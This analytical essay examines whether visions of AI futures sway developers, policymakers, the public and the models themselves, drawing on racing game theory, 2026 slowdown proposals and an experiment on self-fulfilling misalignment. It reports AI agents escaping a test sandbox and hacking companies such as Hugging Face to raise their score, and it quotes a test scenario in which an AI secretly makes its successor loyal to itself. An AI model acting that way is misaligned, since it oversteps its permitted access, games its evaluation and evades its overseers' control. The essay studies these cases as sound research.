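Suppose two developers can each proceed carefully or race. If both are careful, each gains 8, and if both race, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Each developer then gains more by racing whatever the other does, so a vision that made them trust each other completely would not stop them. But if racing alone were worth only 6, trust would help, because each developer would do better by being careful if it was more than 60% sure the other would be too.

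The abundance cluster is in effect a claim that AI can turn the first situation into the second. If AI makes the economy enormous, a fair share of it may be nearly as good as all of it. As the survey points out, this assumes that rivals believe in the coming abundance and care more about what they have than about having more than others. Abundance doesn't create more status, and an AI or a ruler with unlimited ambitions would still want all of it.

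Amodei's own plan relies less on shared hopes. He thinks a world dominated by AI-powered dictatorships would be terrible, so he favours an "entente" in which democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by blocking their adversaries' access to chips, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that support them. The plan might coordinate the allies well, but an adversary's government could read his essay as a reason to race harder.

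Sincere speeches at summits would be weak evidence that a vision had coordinated rivals. It would be stronger evidence if developers or governments agreed to slow down even though it put them at a disadvantage, kept to the agreement, and had not already been planning to slow down.

### Making other options thinkable

Critics of the AI race want to be able to say what should be done instead, as opponents of nuclear power could with Denmark's alternative energy plan. The Pro-Human Declaration contrasts a "race to replace" people with developing controllable AI tools that make people more capable.

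The best evidence for this claim would be a record of the options that officials discussed before and after the vision appeared. The sponsors have published a poll instead. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% of 1,004 likely American voters preferred a statement in which humans stay in charge and companies are responsible for harm, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, wrote both statements. In its summary, the popular one mentions no cost, such as delayed cures for diseases. The poll also took place in February, before the declaration came out in March, so the support already existed. The declaration might show politicians that people as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice will back the same list.

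### Would good rules and markets be enough?

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that anyone needs to design the future. Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Governments could break up monopolies, tax the harm that AI companies cause, and then let people choose for themselves. The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on any single vision being right.

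But such an efficient result can still leave billions of people poor. Under a second theorem, markets can reach any efficient result, including a fair one, if a government first redistributes enough wealth. Fairness then depends largely on the redistribution, and deciding how to redistribute requires some idea of a good outcome. People also disagree about whether tax systems and competition authorities could control companies that run superintelligent AI.

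The survey's distinction between destinations and generators narrows this disagreement. A destination vision describes an end state, while a generator vision describes a process that should keep producing good results. Markets with strong rules, liberal pluralism and viatopia are all generators. But if a set of rules counts as a vision, almost any policy does, and the claim that AI strategy needs one becomes nearly trivial. The claim that people need a picture of life under the rules is more interesting, and the market argument is a reasonable objection to it.

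### Disasters and ideals

The survey itself accepts that people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* makes the same point against MacAskill's approach. A reader of Forethought's newsletter writes more bluntly that if "we" could hold a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would already have done it.

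The Pro-Human Declaration fits this objection well. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a very mixed group wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute's president calls it a "North Star", but the declaration's description of a good future is only a few lines long. The rest is 33 principles, 11 of which have titles starting with "No", "Avoid" or "Avoiding". Most of the others are also limits or duties. Conservatives and trade unionists could agree that companies must not exploit children without agreeing on what a good childhood is.

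Agreement on ideals can quickly fail, for example over the importance of work. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not economic labour. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supported the declaration's spirit but added a statement calling work an essential element of human dignity. Both are hopeful about the future, but they would probably design very different economies.

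MacAskill would reply that rivals can agree on primary goods without agreeing on an ideal. Charbel-Raphael, commenting on viatopia, cites the UN Charter as a document that produced "alignment without uniformity". It is a good example, but the Charter opens by invoking a disaster, promising "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war". The victorious powers also gave themselves vetoes.

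### Locking in mistakes

A government with superintelligent AI might be able to impose its ideal permanently, along with any mistakes in it. This argument against utopias is one of MacAskill's main reasons for proposing a waypoint, which he calls viatopia. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left later generations to experiment.

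The comparison also shows that a process can preserve its authors' errors, just as an end state can. The Convention protected the slave trade until 1808 and barred any amendment of that protection before then.

The survey also finds that keeping options open requires someone with the power to stop others from closing them, and that this power may itself have to be nearly permanent. Making the world safe enough for a long period of reflection would probably require irreversible decisions about global government and AI, which are among the decisions the reflection is supposed to consider. The survey suggests that rules could be hard but possible to change, like a constitution. Such rules are at least easier to correct than a fixed ideal, so this is a stronger objection to detailed utopias than to viatopia.

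### Whose vision is it?

In the most famous positive vision of AI, Amodei explains why he usually says little about its benefits. Companies that promote them can look like propagandists, he writes, and some AI leaders talk like prophets. He also thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still do a lot about the risks. This is a strong argument against positive visions.

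The benefits companies promise are usually the ones nobody opposes. The survey calls this the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus and says it leaves out who will hold power. The omission helps the companies, because readers who want a cure soon have a reason to let them work quickly. Amodei does discuss power between countries, but the strategy he recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

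An author with a stake in the outcome can still be right. In January 2026 Amodei published a long warning in which, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he questions whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. But a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, so it doesn't fully remove the suspicion of self-interest. A more informative test is whether a vision requires its author to give anything up, and whether the author's company does so when the time comes. The carmakers' hydrogen promises would have failed that test.

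### How AI differs from energy and cities

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, whereas Sacramento's Blueprint needed 28 local governments and many builders. A vision could therefore change a great deal by persuading a handful of people, as Licklider's views changed ARPA's spending. MacAskill points out that a few people inside the companies already decide how AI systems behave towards millions of users. Developers can even train a model on a written account of good behaviour, a direct influence that Lovins never had over power stations. But a small group can also negotiate directly, as the leading chipmakers did when they no longer needed an industry roadmap, and it can ignore everyone else's vision.

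The speed of AI development mostly makes it harder for visions to steer it. Danish researchers published their energy plan nine years before parliament rejected nuclear power, and most of the follow-up to the Dutch protein project took about a decade. The entire transformation Amodei describes would take five to ten years. A coalition that spends three years in workshops may find that companies have already built what it wanted to discuss. But visions seem to have the most influence before people make a decision, and people have not yet settled how to share AI's benefits or which decisions to leave to it.

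The rewards for moving first are the most serious obstacle, and visions of energy and cities rarely had to overcome anything like them. A city that delayed its cycle lanes lost little, but a company that delays its next model may lose customers and investors, and a government that delays may fear losing a war. In the race example, that fear keeps the prize for racing alone at 10.

Nobody has agreed on a measure of success for the AI visions either, whereas chipmakers could aim for a number of nanometres and Swedish officials could count deaths. Parts of the visions do include numbers that a forecaster could check. Amodei's dream scenario is 20% annual growth in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present income in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's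 roughly $13,000, though population growth in the region would add about two years. MacAskill's list would be harder to score. Statisticians can count wars and measure incomes, but nobody has a way to measure whether better arguments are winning.

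## What visions of AI have done so far

Most accounts of a future with very capable AI are too recent to compare with the society that results. But they have already reached audiences including the public, investors, legislators and AI models. There is much better evidence of their effects on the models than on the people.

### What the public can picture

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

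The 60 students found bad futures easier to imagine than good ones. Fifty brought up science fiction without being asked, and one described a bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Even students who had never seen *The Terminator* knew its plot. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes, and hardly any of the students could name a hopeful film. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and argue that people who can't picture a better future are less able to debate it or help bring it about.

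The interviews support only the first half of that argument. The students mostly thought the films exaggerated and put any machine uprising 100 to 200 years away, but they considered mildly pleasant futures achievable. Seeing a future vividly portrayed did not make them expect it. Nobody compared them with people who had grown up without such films, or checked whether the few who could describe a good future did anything about it. The students interviewed after ChatGPT relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. Using AI could plausibly explain this difference, but they were different students in a different year.

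Existing experiments cover narrower questions. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot after telling some that it was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Everyone used the same system, but people who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and effective. The hopeful description caused this difference, but the study measured only how people judged a product they had used. In a 2018 survey about "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That link may not be causal, since people choose their own films.

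The closest test of whether imagining a future changes views on policy covered topics other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future where a distant risk has come true. Compared with people who did unrelated writing, participants moved towards the relevant policy by 0.67 standard deviations on satellite cybersecurity, but by only 0.10 on science funding, which could be chance. The effect may have been larger for satellites because few people had firm opinions about them beforehand. These stories were warnings, so the result doesn't show that hopeful ones would work as well. It does suggest that AI can now write a personal version of somebody's vision for every voter, which is somewhat worrying.

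### A contest and a workshop

One way to give the public more hopeful stories about AI is to commission them. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest, with $100,000 in prizes, for detailed accounts of a plausible and positive 2045 in which very capable AI already existed. Entrants wrote short stories set in that world and a timeline of how it came about, so they had to do some of the same reasoning as backcasters.

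The most visible follow-up was a podcast series about the winning worlds, which the institute made in 2023. The contest also got some press coverage. A company or ministry might have used one of the entries, but no such case is well known. Like the Dutch household project, the contest seems to have had no champion to push for its ideas to be used.

The institute's best-known warning was an open letter, published in March 2023, that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and governments and newspapers around the world discussed it, but no laboratory paused. Three years later, Amodei still mentioned the idea in an essay, though only to say that it had made little sense at the time. The letter clearly got more attention than the contest, but that may have little to do with its being a warning rather than a hopeful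 vision, because it also had famous signatories and came out four months after ChatGPT.

In at least one backcasting study, published by Alexandra Köves, Vicsek and others in 2025, AI experts arrived at a vision of "entangled AI", closely connected with well-being, nature and justice. Vicsek and Pinter recommend the method as a way to close the imagination gap, so Vicsek is partly recommending her own work. They also concede that such exercises mostly stay inside expert workshops. It is too early to say that nothing will come of the AI study, since Quist waited about eight years before judging the Dutch protein project. But a vision this general would be hard to recognise in any particular product.

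### How the promise of safe AI raised money

Visions have had a much larger effect on the companies that build AI. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges. The company later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The donors could not expect a financial return, so the vision is the most likely reason they gave.

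Fear was part of that vision from the start. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through a lawsuit between them. In 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped its rival DeepMind get funded. Altman may have been teasing him, but if the remark is even partly true, Yudkowsky's warnings about AI helped start the race to build it.

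Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the vision behind it. He joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medicine, and came to believe that how risky AI would be depended on how people built it. He thought a company that built AI carefully could draw the rest of the industry into a "Race to the Top", because rivals would have to match its safety practices to attract the best staff. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward.

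Anthropic's early investors seem to have believed in its vision. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on the dangers of AI for years, led the first investment round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation also funded such research, led the next, of $580 million. Google and Amazon later invested billions, but they might have backed any laboratory with comparable models. So might Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had created a profit-making arm.

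It is harder to tell whether the Race to the Top works. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety measures to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account. But an outside group of evaluators had been promoting the same idea, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example is therefore only one of at least three possible reasons the other two companies published their policies.

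The vision probably sped up competition. Anthropic, founded to be more careful, finished the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid hastening the race. OpenAI, founded so that Google would not develop advanced AI first, released ChatGPT that November, which pushed Google to hurry out a competitor. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. It is unclear what would have happened without OpenAI, because Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and already had an unreleased chatbot. The race might have started a year or two later, or with different companies in front.

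Critics think Anthropic's commercial success has changed how far anyone should trust its vision. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that a leaked bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than a rival proposal already in Congress. However, Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a delay in training in November. So Anthropic has given up something for its vision, but not enough to lose its lead.

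### What prompted the proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies asked governments to slow or control AI development. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. It asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) went further and proposed slowing down. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition's letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards.

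The reasons given in these documents can be compared directly.

| Document | Desirable future | Danger ahead | Past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | A phrase about "a dramatically better future" | Automated AI research outrunning human control | None |
| Amodei's September essay | An opening paragraph on cured diseases, growth and democracy | The same, which he thinks has begun | The break-in at Hugging Face |
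| Letter that ARI published | None | Catastrophic and perhaps existential risk | The summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts |

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity test. They had hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to get a higher score. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

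The statement's main idea was older than the break-in a week earlier, so the break-in alone doesn't explain the statement. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Amodei had already complained, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved all 70 comments that signatories had published on the first day. Only one mentions Hugging Face. Roughly a dozen mention AI speeding up its own development, and about as many mention AI's benefits, usually in half a sentence. None describes what a good future would look like. People don't always know or state why they sign something, but the comments suggest that signatories were reacting mainly to what they saw at work.

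Nobody in those comments mentions "AI 2027" either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published this scenario in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI that does AI research slips out of its developers' control, and in one of its two endings nearly everyone dies. Vice President J. D. Vance said that he had read it. The scenario and the employees' statement describe the same danger, so the scenario may well have shaped how some of the employees thought. But they could also have got the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, or from watching their own tools improve. The only documented influence is that of the statement on Kokotajlo, who became more optimistic after it appeared, according to Mowshowitz's long commentary on it, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

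The incidents seem to have mattered more to politicians. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator to test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. Like most of the Pro-Human Declaration, these are rules against harm. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored that declaration, also signed the September letter, which describes no desirable future.

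Neither hopeful visions nor warnings alone had produced proposals like these. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" came out in 2024 and "AI 2027" in 2025, but serious proposals to slow down came only after AI began writing most of the laboratories' code and attacking other companies. The warnings may still have made these events easier to interpret, much as the Icarus scenario seems to have made South Africa's economic figures more alarming to the Mont Fleur group. Without the warnings, officials might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure. Nobody can test this now, but a researcher could ask officials which accounts of AI they know before the next incident, then compare how they respond to it.

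The hopeful phrases may have had two less obvious uses. One is to attract signatures. Researcher Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the words "To realize AI's potential" because they present AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz answers that such wording was needed to get so many signatures, which is probably right, although nobody tried a version without it. The other use is to justify a more limited slowdown. Amodei cites the great benefits of AI as one reason to reject a complete pause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts those benefits without arguing for them. If the vision changed Amodei's plan, it probably made the plan less restrictive.

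### Stories as training data

Developers also train new models on text that includes all these accounts of AI, hopeful and frightening. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous sample of human writing. If much of that writing describes AI that lies and seizes power, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means behaving in ways that developers and users don't want. As in Merton's bank run, a story could help make itself true, but here nobody would have to believe it.

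Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most material about AI removed, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus roughly 1% AI-written documents. These documents, nearly 15 million in all, included news articles, research papers and science fiction. They showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version, and well for the other.

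The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

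| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is unusually direct causal evidence, because the versions had the same design and differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The team trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but a drop from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be.

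Adding millions of frightening stories raised the misaligned share by six points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones, which is less harm than one might expect. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter took out neutral and hopeful writing along with the dystopias, so the improvement can't all be attributed to removing dystopias. The experiment therefore gives weak support for telling people to stop writing scenarios like "AI 2027" and much stronger support for writing more stories of AI behaving well. Many of the helpful documents were not cheerful, since they show an AI considering something harmful and explain why it chooses not to do it.

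After this stage, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on people's or other models' preferences before releasing it. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this with all four models and also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the good stories. Oddly, the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. Training on the good stories lowered average scores on general tests by about four percentage points.

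A single essay would have little effect on a model. The experiment added about 5.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a 15,000-word essay is about 20,000 tokens. Matching the experiment would therefore take 275,000 such essays. Adding 500 million tokens at the very end of training worked nearly as well, but that is still 25,000 essays. A developer can generate that many by machine, but an outside author can't make a developer train on them, so developers control this way of steering AI.

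The models were also small and far less capable than the best ones, and they only chose between two written options, with no tools or long tasks in which to misbehave. Tice and colleagues also found that the good stories didn't protect a model against a known problem, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a long task and trying to get a high test score, and nobody has yet shown that better stories would have stopped them.
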